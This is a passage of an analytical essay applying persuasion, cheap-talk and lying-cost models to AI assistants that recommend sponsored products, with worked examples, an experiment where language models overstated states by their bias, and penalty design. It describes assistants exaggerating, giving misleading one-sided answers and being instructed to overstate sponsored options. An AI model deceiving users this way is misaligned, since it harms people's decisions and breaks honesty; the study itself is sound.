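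A company has 100 products, 30 good and 70 bad, and wants to sell them all. Buyers cannot tell which is which, and buy only if a product is at least as likely to be good as bad. The company's best rule is to recommend all 30 good products and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the 60 recommended products are then good, so buyers are just willing to buy them all. The company would lose sales by recommending fewer bad products, and if it recommended even one more, the odds would fall below even and buyers would stop buying.

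The buyers know the rule and still buy 30 bad products. They also gain nothing from the recommendations. If they bought nothing, they would be right about the 70 bad products. Under the company's rule, they are right about the 30 good ones they buy and the 40 bad ones they avoid, which also makes 70. The same example shows how much the conditions of reporting matter:

| Conditions | Products bought | Correct decisions |
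|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Cheap talk | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Hard evidence, suspicious buyers | 30 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Rule fixed in advance | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Under cheap talk, the company would recommend every product, so buyers would learn nothing and buy nothing. If it had hard evidence, it would prove which products are good, and buyers would conclude from its silence that the rest are bad.

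Giving the company better information to pass on does not necessarily help the audience. Murra-Anton and Serrano (2023), in *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication*, analysed a sponsor who wants the public to approve a bill and can draw on outside evidence, such as clinical trials. The sponsor could slant its reports so that the public gained nothing from them, however accurate the evidence was. An independent outlet that researched the evidence itself could help the public, but only if its information was accurate enough.

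A deployed model resembles this kind of commitment in some ways. The company trains it and writes its instructions before any user asks a question, and the same settings then produce millions of answers. A system whose answers vary from one conversation to the next can also easily recommend 3 in every 7 bad products. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of realistic commitment include a school's grading policy and a rating agency's procedure for scoring hospitals. A recommendation system is fairly similar to a rating agency.

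But commitment works only if the audience knows the rule and trusts the company to keep it. Users don't know how often an assistant recommends bad products, and the company can change the assistant's instructions without telling them. In the example, a company that announced the 3-in-7 rule and then secretly recommended everything would sell 40 more products until buyers noticed. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) models AI advice as cheap talk because language models usually answer after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders have verified.

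That seems to be the better default for today's assistants. Regular audits with published results would move them closer to commitment, but this might help the company more than its users. In the example, making the rule credible raises sales from 0 to 60 but leaves the number of correct decisions at 70. An auditor should therefore judge the rule itself as well as whether the company follows it.

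The commitment benchmark is useful even where no company can commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as it could through any other form of communication with the same audience. In the example, no scheme can sell more than 60 products to buyers who reason correctly, so a penalty never has to outweigh more than 60 sales. The limit does not hold for credulous buyers, who might buy all 100.

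Laboratory evidence from people broadly supports these predictions. Fréchette and colleagues had senders choose a public reporting rule, then privately choose a second rule after learning the state. The message came from the public rule with a known probability, and otherwise from the private one. As theory predicts, raising that probability made communication more informative when senders could lie, and less informative when they could only withhold information. When the public rule always applied, being able to verify messages should have made no difference. Communication was nevertheless more informative when receivers could verify them, partly because some senders behaved as if the public rule never applied. Requiring verifiable statements may therefore help more than the theory implies.

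### How language models report

Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran the Crawford–Sobel game on eight language models. Each model received the state to six decimal places, the bias b and both sides' payoffs, and had to send one short message without explanation. They tested biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, using the same 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

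The researchers first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B in a preregistered run of 12,000 calls. They later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and two more prompts, for a total of 39,569 calls. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4 percent of its answers broke the required format.

The audience was a statistical procedure, the decoder, rather than a person or model. The decoder used other messages in the same condition to estimate which state each message tended to go with, and that estimate served as the audience's decision. Informativeness measures how much the decision reveals about the state, from 0 for nothing to 1 for *full revelation*, where the audience can infer the state exactly from the report. The table covers the three original prompts.

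| Bias b | Intervals in equilibrium | Informativeness in equilibrium | Informativeness of the models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 4.5 |

The models typically added their bias to the state and reported the sum. They did not use intervals. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and at b = 0 the models reported the state itself. Telling them to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

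A message can fully reveal the state without being literally true. If the state is 0.50 and a model with a bias of 0.12 sends "0.62", the number is wrong, but an audience that knows the bias can recover the state. The models added their bias in this way even when the prompt stressed honesty. This isn't clearly lying, though, because the prompts asked for a message rather than the state, and a bare number could be a suggested decision.

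People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the equilibrium predicts, according to earlier studies that Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite. The language models may have done so because they couldn't work out the equilibrium. To test this, the researchers gave each model a hint that the equilibrium consists of intervals and told it how many there are. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent, and the four older models almost never did.

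The hint doesn't prove that the reasoning models derived the intervals themselves, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. In a further test, the researchers specified more intervals than were possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages, while no other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 often replied with a bare label such as "Interval 9", so it may only have been reproducing intervals for whatever number it received.

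The researchers also had to correct their decoder. The original version took the first number in each message and fitted a single line relating those numbers to the states. This worked for bare numbers, but after the hint it took "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval solution in 80 percent of its messages, but the original decoder found only two intervals and an informativeness of 0.170. A corrected decoder, which treated intervals, labels and single values separately, found six intervals and an informativeness of 0.540. The researchers also searched the messages directly for correct intervals, without a fitted model, and the percentages above come from that search. Anyone auditing a real assistant faces the same risk, because a measure of what the audience could learn depends on assumptions about how the audience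 reads the answer.

These results don't show that the models are honest when lying would benefit them, because vagueness didn't benefit them in this experiment. The decoder had learned to subtract each model's bias, so a model with b = 0.04 lost 0.0016 if it revealed the state but would have lost 0.0148 if it had used the equilibrium intervals. Accordingly, the hint increased the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

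### Why the audience has to know the bias

The decoder learned each model's bias from many messages paired with the true states, which users don't have. A user who takes "0.62" at face value makes a decision that is 0.12 too high, which gives the intermediary its highest payoff. Adding b is the intermediary's best strategy when the audience believes every number, but it gains nothing when the audience subtracts b. If a company trained its assistant on the reactions of users who had learned to subtract b, the assistant might learn to exaggerate more.

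A constant exaggeration does limited damage in this game. At b = 0.04, a completely credulous audience has a squared loss of 0.0016, compared with 0.0132 for the fully rational audience in the interval equilibrium. Uncertainty about the bias is harder to correct for. If half of all assistants have a bias of 0.12, the other half have none, and the user can't tell them apart, the best single correction is to subtract 0.06, which leaves the user wrong by about 0.06 every time.

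Comparisons are more vulnerable, because the bias usually favours only one of the options. Suppose that a sponsored dishwasher has a true quality of 0.60 and an unsponsored one 0.65. An assistant that adds 0.12 to the sponsored machine reports 0.72 and 0.65, so a credulous shopper buys the worse machine. A shopper who subtracts the same amount from both numbers does too. If a label identifies the sponsored machine, the shopper knows that 0.72 is too high, but may still not know whether it is too high by more than 0.07, which determines which machine is better.

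## Setting the size of a penalty for false reports

The predictions so far assume that the intermediary loses nothing by making a false report. A fine, a contract that refunds customers for wrong answers, or a penalty during training creates a *lying cost*, which is what the intermediary loses when its report departs from the truth. Raising it can prevent many wrong decisions or none. Economists developed the models below for news outlets, financial analysts and company managers, so applying them to AI systems again extends them beyond their original subjects.

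### Costs that grow with the lie

In most of these models, the cost rises with the distance between the report and the truth. A common formula is

lying cost = k × (report − truth)²,

where k is the intensity of the cost. At k = 1, an assistant that overstates a dishwasher's advantage by half a unit loses 0.25, and one that overstates it by a full unit loses 1.

*Influential News and Policy-making* (Vaccari, 2021) gives two reasons why larger lies should cost the source more. They take more work to make credible, and they are more likely to be exposed and seriously damage the source's reputation. The first reason hardly applies to a language model, which can write a large exaggeration as easily as a small one. The second does apply, and a regulator can strengthen it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* points out that the chance of detection need not rise with the size of the misstatement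 if the penalty rises more than proportionally with it. If the chance of detection and the fine each rise in proportion to the misstatement, their product, the expected fine, is the squared cost in the formula.

The formula gives an expected cost, because a company pays only when somebody detects a false report and traces it to the company. Suppose a regulator wants a half-unit overstatement to cost the company $40 on average, as much as the commission it earns. If the detection probability is 1 in 50, the fine has to be $2,000. If it is 1 in 500, the same fine costs the company $4 on average, so k is a tenth as large.

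A graded penalty also needs a scale for measuring error, such as those for prices, dates and test scores. If an assistant only tells the shopper to buy A, its report is either right or wrong, so the penalty can't depend on the size of the error.

### Exaggeration that the audience can undo

The simplest results concern decisions of degree, such as how much to pay for a machine. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) added lying costs to the Crawford–Sobel game from the previous section, where b is the intermediary's bias. If the scale has no upper limit, then with any lying cost, however small, there is an equilibrium in which the audience learns the exact state instead of a vague interval. The intermediary overstates every state, except possibly the lowest, and the audience works out the true one.

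To see how far it overstates, suppose that the intermediary adds v to every state and the audience subtracts v. If the intermediary adds slightly more, by an amount ε, the audience's decision rises by ε. That decision was b too low for the intermediary, so its loss from the decision falls from b² to (b − ε)², a gain of about 2bε. Its lying cost rises from kv² to k(v + ε)², an increase of about 2kvε. The two balance when

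v = b/k.

With a bias b of 0.04, the overstatement is 0.16 at k = 0.25, 0.04 at k = 1 and 0.01 at k = 4. If the scale starts at 0, a system reporting the lowest state has no reason to exaggerate, because no lower state could be mistaken for it. The overstatement then rises from zero towards b/k as the state increases. At k = 1, it reaches nine-tenths of b/k at a state of 0.056.

The intermediary gains nothing by exaggerating, because the audience subtracts the whole exaggeration. But if the intermediary stopped, the audience would still subtract v and end up with too low an estimate. The intermediary therefore incurs a lying cost of about b²/k on every report. This cost is 0.0064 at k = 0.25 and 0.0004 at k = 4, so a company in this position pays less in penalties when the penalties are stricter.

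*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses scales with a maximum, as most rating scales have. If a product deserves 98 out of 100, its seller cannot overstate it by 4. This limit makes full revelation impossible, however large k is. Products of lower quality still get separate, inflated scores, but those of the highest quality all get the maximum.

The pooled range at the top has a length p, which depends on the state at its lower edge. There, the intermediary must be indifferent between giving that state its own report and giving it the top one:

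bp − p²/4 = k(p² − v²).

The left side is what it gains when the audience believes this state is an average member of the top group, and the right side is the extra penalty for lying. The table uses a bias of 0.04 and a scale from 0 to 1, and includes the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium for comparison.

| k | Usual overstatement | States sharing the top report | Audience's typical error |
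|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | – | 0.51 to 1 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.945 to 1 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.985 to 1 | 0.001 |

Even the weakest penalty here, k = 0.25, removes more than four-fifths of the typical error, although nearly all reports are still false by up to 0.16. The penalty helps the audience because it makes different states lead to different reports.

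A weak penalty achieves much less when the bias is large. In the same model, the reports reveal nothing if the bias b is at least k + 0.25. With a bias of 0.5, raising k from 0 to 0.25 changes no decision.

The penalty also affects whether a user should let the assistant decide, as when an AI agent makes a purchase itself. If the agent has a bias of 0.04 and makes the decision it prefers, the user's average squared loss is 0.0016. Without a penalty, a user who listens to the agent and then decides loses 0.0132, so delegation is better. With k at 0.25, a user who listens and then decides loses only about 0.0003. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that deciding for oneself is better whenever k is at least 0.25 and the bias is below 3/16.

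These equilibria still hold if the intermediary can decline to answer without penalty, at least when it always wants the audience to believe the state is the highest one. But the audience has to treat a refusal as a sign of the lowest state. Users of today's assistants have little reason to do that, because assistants refuse for many other reasons.

### Users who take the number literally

Kartik and his co-authors also considered an audience in which some people take every report literally. They removed the lying cost and assumed that the intermediary cares about the average decision across the whole audience. If a fraction α of the audience is credulous, an intermediary with bias b overstates by b/α. With a bias of 0.04, the overstatement is 0.08 when half the audience is credulous and 0.4 when a tenth is.

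Experienced users subtract the exaggeration and decide correctly. Credulous users overshoot by so much that the average decision is exactly the one the intermediary wants. As more users learn to discount the reports, those who haven't learned do worse. Total harm also rises, because the average squared loss across the audience is b²/α, which is 0.0032 when half are credulous and 0.016 when a tenth are. Teaching most users to be skeptical could therefore hurt the rest, unless something else limits exaggeration.

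The case for regulation depends on whether some people are credulous. If everybody discounts a biased firm's reports correctly, as in the cheap-talk game, the firm would benefit from getting rid of its bias. But if some investors are credulous, a bank profits from misleading them and may not voluntarily separate its research from its investment banking. Kartik and colleagues use this point to explain why the bank might need a legal order to do so. The order protects credulous investors and doesn't affect the others, who could already correct for the bias. A rule that separated an assistant's answers from the sale of advertising would have a similar justification.

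The intermediary stops exaggerating at some point here only because it doesn't want the decision to be too high. A company that simply wants the shopper to buy A has no such reason to limit its exaggeration, and credulous shoppers do nothing to restrain it.

### Choosing between two options

Vaccari's model fits that company better. In it, a news outlet knows how much better one candidate is than the other, and a voter reads the outlet's report and chooses a candidate. The outlet gets a fixed gain if its favourite wins and incurs a penalty of k times the square of the size of any misstatement. In the full model, the candidates also adjust their policies to the penalty, but here the options stay fixed.

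The running example has the same structure. A's advantage lies between −3 and 3, the audience's threshold is 0, the assistant's threshold is −1, and the gain is 1.

The assistant's *reach* is the largest misstatement that still pays. A misstatement of d costs kd², which equals the gain when

d = √(gain/k).

At k = 1 the reach is 1, and the reports follow from it in four steps.

1. Suppose the assistant reported the truth and the audience believed it. At a state of −0.3, the assistant could then report 0.1, pay 0.16 and gain 1. Truthful reporting is therefore not an equilibrium.
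2. A skeptical audience will not choose A on a small positive number. A report of 0.2 is within reach of every state down to −0.8.
3. To win over this audience, the assistant needs a report r such that the states behind it average at least 0. The lowest state that can afford to send r is r − 1. If all states from r − 1 to r send it, their average is r − 0.5, which is 0 when r = 0.5.
4. The assistant therefore reports 0.5 in every state from −0.5 to 0.5, and the audience is just willing to choose A. Above 0.5, the truth is convincing and costs nothing. Below −0.5, a convincing lie would cost more than 1, so the assistant reports the truth and the audience chooses B.

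Under *partial revelation*, the audience learns only a range for some states. This range lies around the audience's threshold rather than at the top of the scale, because a lie there can change a choice between two options. An assistant gains nothing by reporting product A's advantage as 3 instead of 2 if the shopper will buy A either way.

The audience chooses wrongly when the state is between −0.5 and 0, which happens in 8.3 percent of cases. The assistant also reports falsely when the state is between 0 and 0.5, where both sides prefer A. If the state were 0.2 and the assistant reported "0.2", the audience would suspect a lie and choose B, so the assistant has to exaggerate to get the audience to choose A. Vaccari calls these exaggerations white lies, and at k = 1 they make up half of all false reports.

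### The k at which decisions improve

A lower k lengthens the reach, but the pooled range cannot extend below −1, because there the assistant prefers B as well. It stops growing when half the reach equals the width of the conflict of interest, which is 1 here. In general, if c is that width, this happens at

k = gain/(4c²).

Here the threshold is k = 0.25. At or below it, the assistant gets the outcome it prefers in every state where the two sides disagree. (The threshold printed in Vaccari's paper has an extra factor that is inconsistent with the paper's condition on the candidates' policies. The version above follows directly from the paper's result on reporting.)

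| k | Reach | States pooled in one report | Wrong choices | Average penalty per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | −1 to 1 | 16.7% | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −1 to 1 | 16.7% | 0.111 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 4.2% | 0.028 |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.125 to 0.125 | 2.1% | 0.014 |

Up to k = 0.25, a higher penalty takes more money from the company but leaves the rate of wrong choices at 16.7 percent, the same as with no penalty. Above 0.25, k has to quadruple to halve that rate. Reducing it to 1 percent would take a k of about 69. The wrong choices that remain do less damage, however, because they occur when the two options are nearly equal.

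The fines a regulator collects are a poor measure of success, as the last column shows. They rise while the penalty fails to change decisions, then fall as it starts to change them. The company pays similar amounts at k = 0.1 and k = 1, though the audience makes twice as many mistakes at k = 0.1.

The range in which a penalty has no effect depends on an assumption about the gain. In Vaccari's model, the outlet gains the full amount even in a state where it barely prefers its candidate. That assumption may fit an owner who simply wants one side to win. The dishwasher company's gain, however, shrinks as A gets worse, because lost future business cancels more of its $40 commission, leaving almost nothing near −1.

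Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study intermediaries whose gain varies with the state in this way. If $40 counts as 1, the company's gain at state s is 1 + s. The pooled range still runs from −r to r, but its lowest state now has to satisfy

1 − r = k(2r)².

The share of wrong choices falls as soon as k rises above zero, to 12.8 percent at k = 0.1, 10.3 percent at 0.25, 6.5 percent at 1 and 3.7 percent at 4. Lenient penalties therefore help against a company whose interest in the sale fades as the product gets worse, but may not help against one with a fixed prize. A regulator that doesn't know which kind of company it faces should test a proposed penalty against the fixed prize, where the results are worse at every k.

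### How strong a report the audience requires

The same penalty can lead to very different decisions, depending on how high a report must be for the audience to choose A. In the next table, only this threshold changes, while k stays at 1 and the gain is fixed.

| Audience chooses A on a report of at least | False reports | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (believes reports literally) | 16.7% | 16.7% |
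| 0.5 (equilibrium best for the intermediary) | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 16.7% | 8.3% |

If the audience believes every number, the assistant will report a little above 0 whenever the true state is between −1 and 0, the range where the two disagree, because the penalty is less than 1. Every false report then leads to a wrong choice. Suppose the audience instead requires a report of 1 before it chooses A. When the true state is −0.1, the assistant would have to overstate by 1.1, and the penalty of 1.21 is enough to deter it. When the true state is 0.1, it has to overstate by only 0.9, so it accepts the penalty of 0.81 and reports 1. The audience then chooses A exactly when it should, although it can't tell whether A's advantage is 0.1 or 0.9.

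To learn how much harm the false reports do, an auditor has to look at what users decide after reading them. The rate of false reports is the same in every row, and the average misstatement is always half a unit, so neither measures the harm.

When users are credulous, k must be four times as large to achieve the same error rate. The assistant can then misreport states as far below 0 as its full reach, whereas with users who are not credulous it can go only half that far in the equilibrium that suits it best. The reach is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so halving it takes a fourfold increase in k. An error rate of 8.3 percent therefore requires a k of 4 rather than 1, and a rate of 4.2 percent requires 16 rather than 4. With credulous users, a k of 1 or less has no effect.

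Too much skepticism also causes mistakes. An audience that requires 1.5 chooses B when A's advantage is between 0 and 0.5, because the penalty for exaggerating enough to meet that requirement would exceed the gain from a sale. The right requirement equals the reach, so it is 2 at k = 0.25 and 0.5 at k = 4. To calculate it, users would have to know what the company gains from a sale and what it expects to pay for a false report. Publishing commissions and penalties would help consumer groups calculate it, though few individual shoppers would do so.

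Requirements of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are all consistent with equilibrium, and choosing among them on theoretical grounds is hard. Sanesi and Vaccari show that two standard tests, which restrict what an audience may conclude from an unexpected report, rule out none of the equilibria under common assumptions about costs. They propose a stricter test, which requires that an audience that might read or record a report slightly inaccurately not treat exactly 1 much more favourably than 0.99. This test selects the least informative equilibrium, which in the example has a requirement of 0.5.

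Vaccari's earlier paper concentrates on the same equilibrium because it is the worst one for the voter, and a cautious regulator would want to prepare for that. But it is the worst only if the audience reasons correctly. Survey evidence on how rarely people open an assistant's sources suggests that many users are closer to the credulous audience in the first row of the table. A regulator should therefore set k for credulous users, unless it has evidence that the product's users discount what they read.

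### Flat and graded fines

Many laws punish false statements regardless of how large the falsehood is. Vaccari quotes one example, the United Kingdom's Representation of the People Act 1983, which makes it an illegal practice to publish "any false statement of fact" about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election.

Suppose the expected penalty is the same for every false report. With a penalty of 0.1 or 0.9, a lie that gains 1 is still worthwhile, so the assistant lies in every state where the two sides disagree. The audience then makes 16.7 percent of its choices wrongly, the same as with no penalty. With a penalty of 1.1, no lie is worthwhile and every report is true. Vaccari makes a similar point about a three-state version of his model with a fixed lying cost, where small changes in the cost generally have no effect.

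If a flat fine is smaller than the gain from a false report, skepticism also doesn't help the audience. Whatever report the audience requires, an assistant whose state is −0.5 can make it and incur the same fine of 0.9. Under a graded penalty, the audience can raise its requirement until meeting it is worthwhile only in the better states.

A flat fine larger than the gain from lying, however, works better than any graded penalty of this form. A squared penalty is close to zero for small misstatements, so some lying near the threshold always yields a net gain. At k = 4, the penalty for overstating by 0.1 is only 0.04. Combining the two can help when the regulator can't make the flat fine large enough. Adding a flat expected fine of 0.5 to a graded penalty with k = 1 shortens the reach from 1 to 0.71 and reduces wrong choices from 8.3 to 5.9 percent.

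The sharp jump at 1 depends on every lie being worth the same. An assistant answers questions about both cheap and expensive products, so its company's gain from a lie varies. If gains were spread evenly between 0 and 2, an expected fine of 1 would deter half of the lies, and each increase of 0.1 would deter another 5 percent. Raising a flat fine would then reduce lying gradually, but the most profitable lies would be the last to disappear. Tying the fine to the company's gain on each sale would solve this problem where that gain is on record, as a commission is.

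Very large fines have drawbacks, including the harm they do to companies that make honest errors. Vaccari cites Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which allowed fines of up to €50 million and came up for revision after it led companies to block too much news content.

### Three assumptions that AI systems strain

In these models, the intermediary knows the state perfectly. An assistant often doesn't, and may give a confident number anyway. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) note that cheap-talk models leave out the person the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a bullshitter, who pays no attention to whether a statement is true. They model this person as a sender who knows no more than the audience. For such a sender, the size of a penalty based on distance from the truth would depend largely on luck. In the running example, an assistant with no information would do best to report 0, and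 at k = 1 it would still lose 3 on average, three times what it could gain. The penalty would give its company a strong reason to have it find out more or decline to answer.

The models also assume that someone weighs the gain from each lie against the penalty. A language model may not do this by itself. The language models in the flight-booking experiments responded little to the size of the commission. The company is more likely to make the comparison, though for a whole policy rather than for one answer. It could produce roughly the predicted reports by instructing the assistant to describe the sponsored machine as clearly better whenever the two are nearly equal. A penalty that makes this instruction unprofitable should lead the company to drop it. But if the company doesn't know that its model exaggerates, or can't train it to stop, a higher k won't shorten the pooled range as predicted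 in the table.

Finally, the audience has to know which way the intermediary is biased. Kartik and colleagues discuss a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the audience can't tell whether the sender is biased. Bad news remains credible, since a biased sender has no reason to invent it, but good news becomes vague. Full revelation is impossible in this model even when the scale has no upper limit, though the model doesn't include lying costs.

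Not knowing the bias also makes it hard to choose how skeptical to be. A shopper who chooses A only when the report is at least 1 never goes wrong with the biased assistant at k = 1. With an honest assistant, the same shopper rejects A whenever its advantage is between 0 and 1, and so chooses wrongly in a sixth of cases. A shopper who takes every report literally is always right with the honest assistant but wrong in a sixth of cases with the biased one. A reliable label on sponsored answers would let the shopper use the right rule for each assistant, so the missing disclosures in the flight-booking experiments are more damaging than they might seem.

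## Choosing between penalties for false statements and for misleading ones

The penalties considered so far depend on how far a report departs from the truth, so they don't cover misleading answers that contain no false statement, such as those in the flight-booking experiments. A penalty for causing false beliefs would cover these answers, but beliefs are harder to prove than false statements. Courts now face the same choice, because companies sued over false AI answers argue that nobody believed the answers or should have.

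### Lies, deception and damage

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines a lie as a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, however the audience interprets it. Sobel adds that anyone enforcing a law against lying would want to judge truth by an objective standard rather than by the speaker's beliefs. A regulator using that standard would not have to show what a language model believes.

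Deception depends on what the audience believes afterwards. A message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the audience closer to the truth. Suppose dishwasher B is the better machine and a shopper starts out giving that a 50 percent chance. The assistant mentions one of B's advantages, which raises the chance to 60 percent, but a full comparison would have raised it to 95. The shopper has learned something and the answer is still deceptive, because Sobel compares it with what the assistant could have said and not with what the shopper believed before. (With more than two possible states, a deceptive message also has to shrink the probability of the truth by at least as large a proportion as that of any other state.)

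Damage depends on the decision. A message is damaging if another one would have led the audience to choose better.

A seller whose exaggerations everybody expects and discounts is lying without deceiving anyone. Sobel notes that people sometimes call this puffery. The white lies in Vaccari's model also do no damage, because they lead the shopper to the better machine, but a fine on false statements would still apply to all of them. A one-sided list of true statements contains no lie but may deceive its audience badly. Lying and deception overlap most when the audience takes everything literally, since every lie then leaves it with a false belief.

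### A model with both penalties

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, analyse a sender who pays for both. They have managers, experts and firms in mind, so applying the results to AI companies is again an extension. The sender gains when the audience's estimate of the state rises:

payoff = estimate − (k/2)(report − official score)² − (e/2)(estimate − truth)²

The middle term is the lying cost, with intensity k, and the last term is the *deception cost*, with intensity e. The factor of ½ makes a lying cost with k = 1 half as severe here as in the previous section. "Truth" means the sender's own best estimate of the state.

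The formula includes the official score because a regulator can only compare a report with some accepted measure, and these measures are imperfect. A laboratory's durability score for a dishwasher may be too high because the test happened to suit that machine. An assistant that knows this from repair records can repeat the score or correct it. Repeating it is truthful by the official measure but misleading, while correcting it risks a fine. Bertomeu and Cheynel call the difference between the score and the truth "language noise".

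They look for an equilibrium in which the report is a linear function of the truth and the noise, and the audience's estimate is a linear function of the report. Let β be the amount by which the estimate rises when the report rises by one. The company exaggerates until the gain from a slightly higher report equals the extra penalties:

β = k(report − official score) + eβ(estimate − truth)

An audience that knows the company's incentives is right on average, so the last term averages zero. The average exaggeration is therefore β/k. The audience's reaction β solves

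eβ² + (kΔ − eλ)β = k,

where Δ is the variance of the official score divided by the variance of the state, and λ measures how good the company's own information is, up to 1 if it knows the state exactly.

Suppose the state and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the company knows the state. Then Δ is 2 and λ is 1. If k = 1 and there is no deception cost, the equation reduces to 2β = 1, so β is 0.5. If both costs are 1, the equation becomes β² + β = 1, so β is 0.62. The share of the state's variance that the audience learns is β(k + eβ)/(k + eβ²).

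| Lying cost k | Deception cost e | Variance learned | Average exaggeration | Average penalty | Squared error of a credulous audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 72% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 52% | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99% | 9.1 | 4.18 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

With a lying cost alone, the company reports the official score, including its flaws, plus a constant exaggeration that the audience subtracts. Raising k shrinks the exaggeration but doesn't help the audience learn more. Adding a deception cost gives the company a reason to filter out the flaws, so the audience learns more. The audience also reacts more strongly to what the company reports, which makes exaggeration more rewarding and raises its average from 0.50 to 0.62.

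The third row shows a risk of strict regulation. Raising the penalty for lying from 1 to 10 nearly eliminates exaggeration but cuts what the audience learns from 72 to 52 percent, because the company goes back to repeating the official score.

### The paradox of tiny lying costs

Cutting the lying penalty, k, to 0.1 has the opposite effect. The audience learns 99 percent, and as k approaches zero it learns everything, however poor the official score is. When the penalty for departing from the score is almost zero, the company has little reason to pass on the score's flaws. It still faces a small penalty that rises with the exaggeration, so the audience can work out how much the company will exaggerate.

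If the lying cost is exactly zero, the linear equilibrium breaks down. The number in a report then has no fixed relation to the state, so the audience can't tell how much to subtract. Reports can still convey which interval the state falls in, as in the cheap-talk game.

Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally. At k = 0.1, the company overstates every state by 9.1 on average, although the state usually lies between −2 and 2. Their model has no maximum, but on a rating scale with one, every product would get the top score and the audience would learn nothing.

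The company's penalty for exaggerating is also large. It averages β²/(2k), which grows without limit as k falls. In the example, the company pays 4.18 per report, compared with 0.38 when k is 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect a sender facing such penalties to refuse to communicate if it can. An AI company can easily do this by having its assistant decline to answer.

They recommend combining a high deception cost (e) with a moderate lying cost (k). What the audience learns depends only on the ratio of e to k, so k = 1 with e = 10 is as informative as k = 0.1 with e = 1, but the exaggeration is a tenth as large and the average penalty is 0.86 instead of 4.18. As e rises further, the lying cost that minimizes the company's average penalty approaches λ divided by the standard deviation of the noise, which is 1 here, and that penalty approaches 1.

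Penalizing only deception is sometimes even cheaper for the company. With no lying cost and a very high e, the company reports in very fine intervals, and its average penalty approaches 0.89 in the example. Adding a lying cost saves the company money only if the state varies enough relative to the noise. When the company knows the state, the state's standard deviation must be more than 1.13 times that of the noise.

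Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider adding a charge proportional to the product of the two departures, so that the penalty is heaviest when a report is both false and misleading. Whatever its size, this charge alone leads the company to filter out half of the noise, and the audience learns 85 percent of the variance in the example. Combined with a high deception cost, it can bring the average penalty close to zero while the audience learns nearly everything. Applied literally, the formula would sometimes give the company a rebate, so they treat it as an argument for leniency towards untruths that mislead nobody, not as a schedule of fines.

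### Audiences that don't correct

All of this assumes that the audience knows the company's gain and corrects for it. In the last column of the table, the audience instead takes every report as its estimate, and the company knows this. With no report, the audience's squared error would be 1, so a lying cost of 1 alone leaves a credulous audience worse off than no report would.

The third and fourth rows have the same error for opposite reasons. At k = 10 the audience picks up the flaws in the official score, and at k = 0.1 it picks up the exaggeration. Combining k = 1 with e = 10 works well for both kinds of audience, which is a better reason to choose it than the limit result.

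Bertomeu and Cheynel's online appendix covers the case where the audience doesn't know how much the sender gains. Penalties for lying can then help the audience learn more, because they limit how much the unknown gain distorts the report. Most users don't know what commission an assistant earns, so this case is probably closer to reality, and it favours keeping a meaningful penalty for lying.

A penalty for deception is much harder to administer than one for false statements. Anybody with the official score can check a report against it, but proving deception requires evidence of what people believed. A regulator could get this evidence from an experiment in which one group of users reads the assistant's answer, another reads a complete comparison of the same products, and both say which product they would buy. If 70 percent choose A after the answer and 45 percent after the comparison, the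 25-point difference measures the deception. The test applies Sobel's benchmark of the best answer available, and it works for omissions as well as lies. It is too expensive to run on every answer, so it suits a sample of common questions.

### Defamation suits over AI answers

Most litigation over false AI answers is about defamation, which requires both a false statement and an effect on someone who received it. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling, lists what a plaintiff there must prove: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that it was defamatory, and injury. A public figure must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

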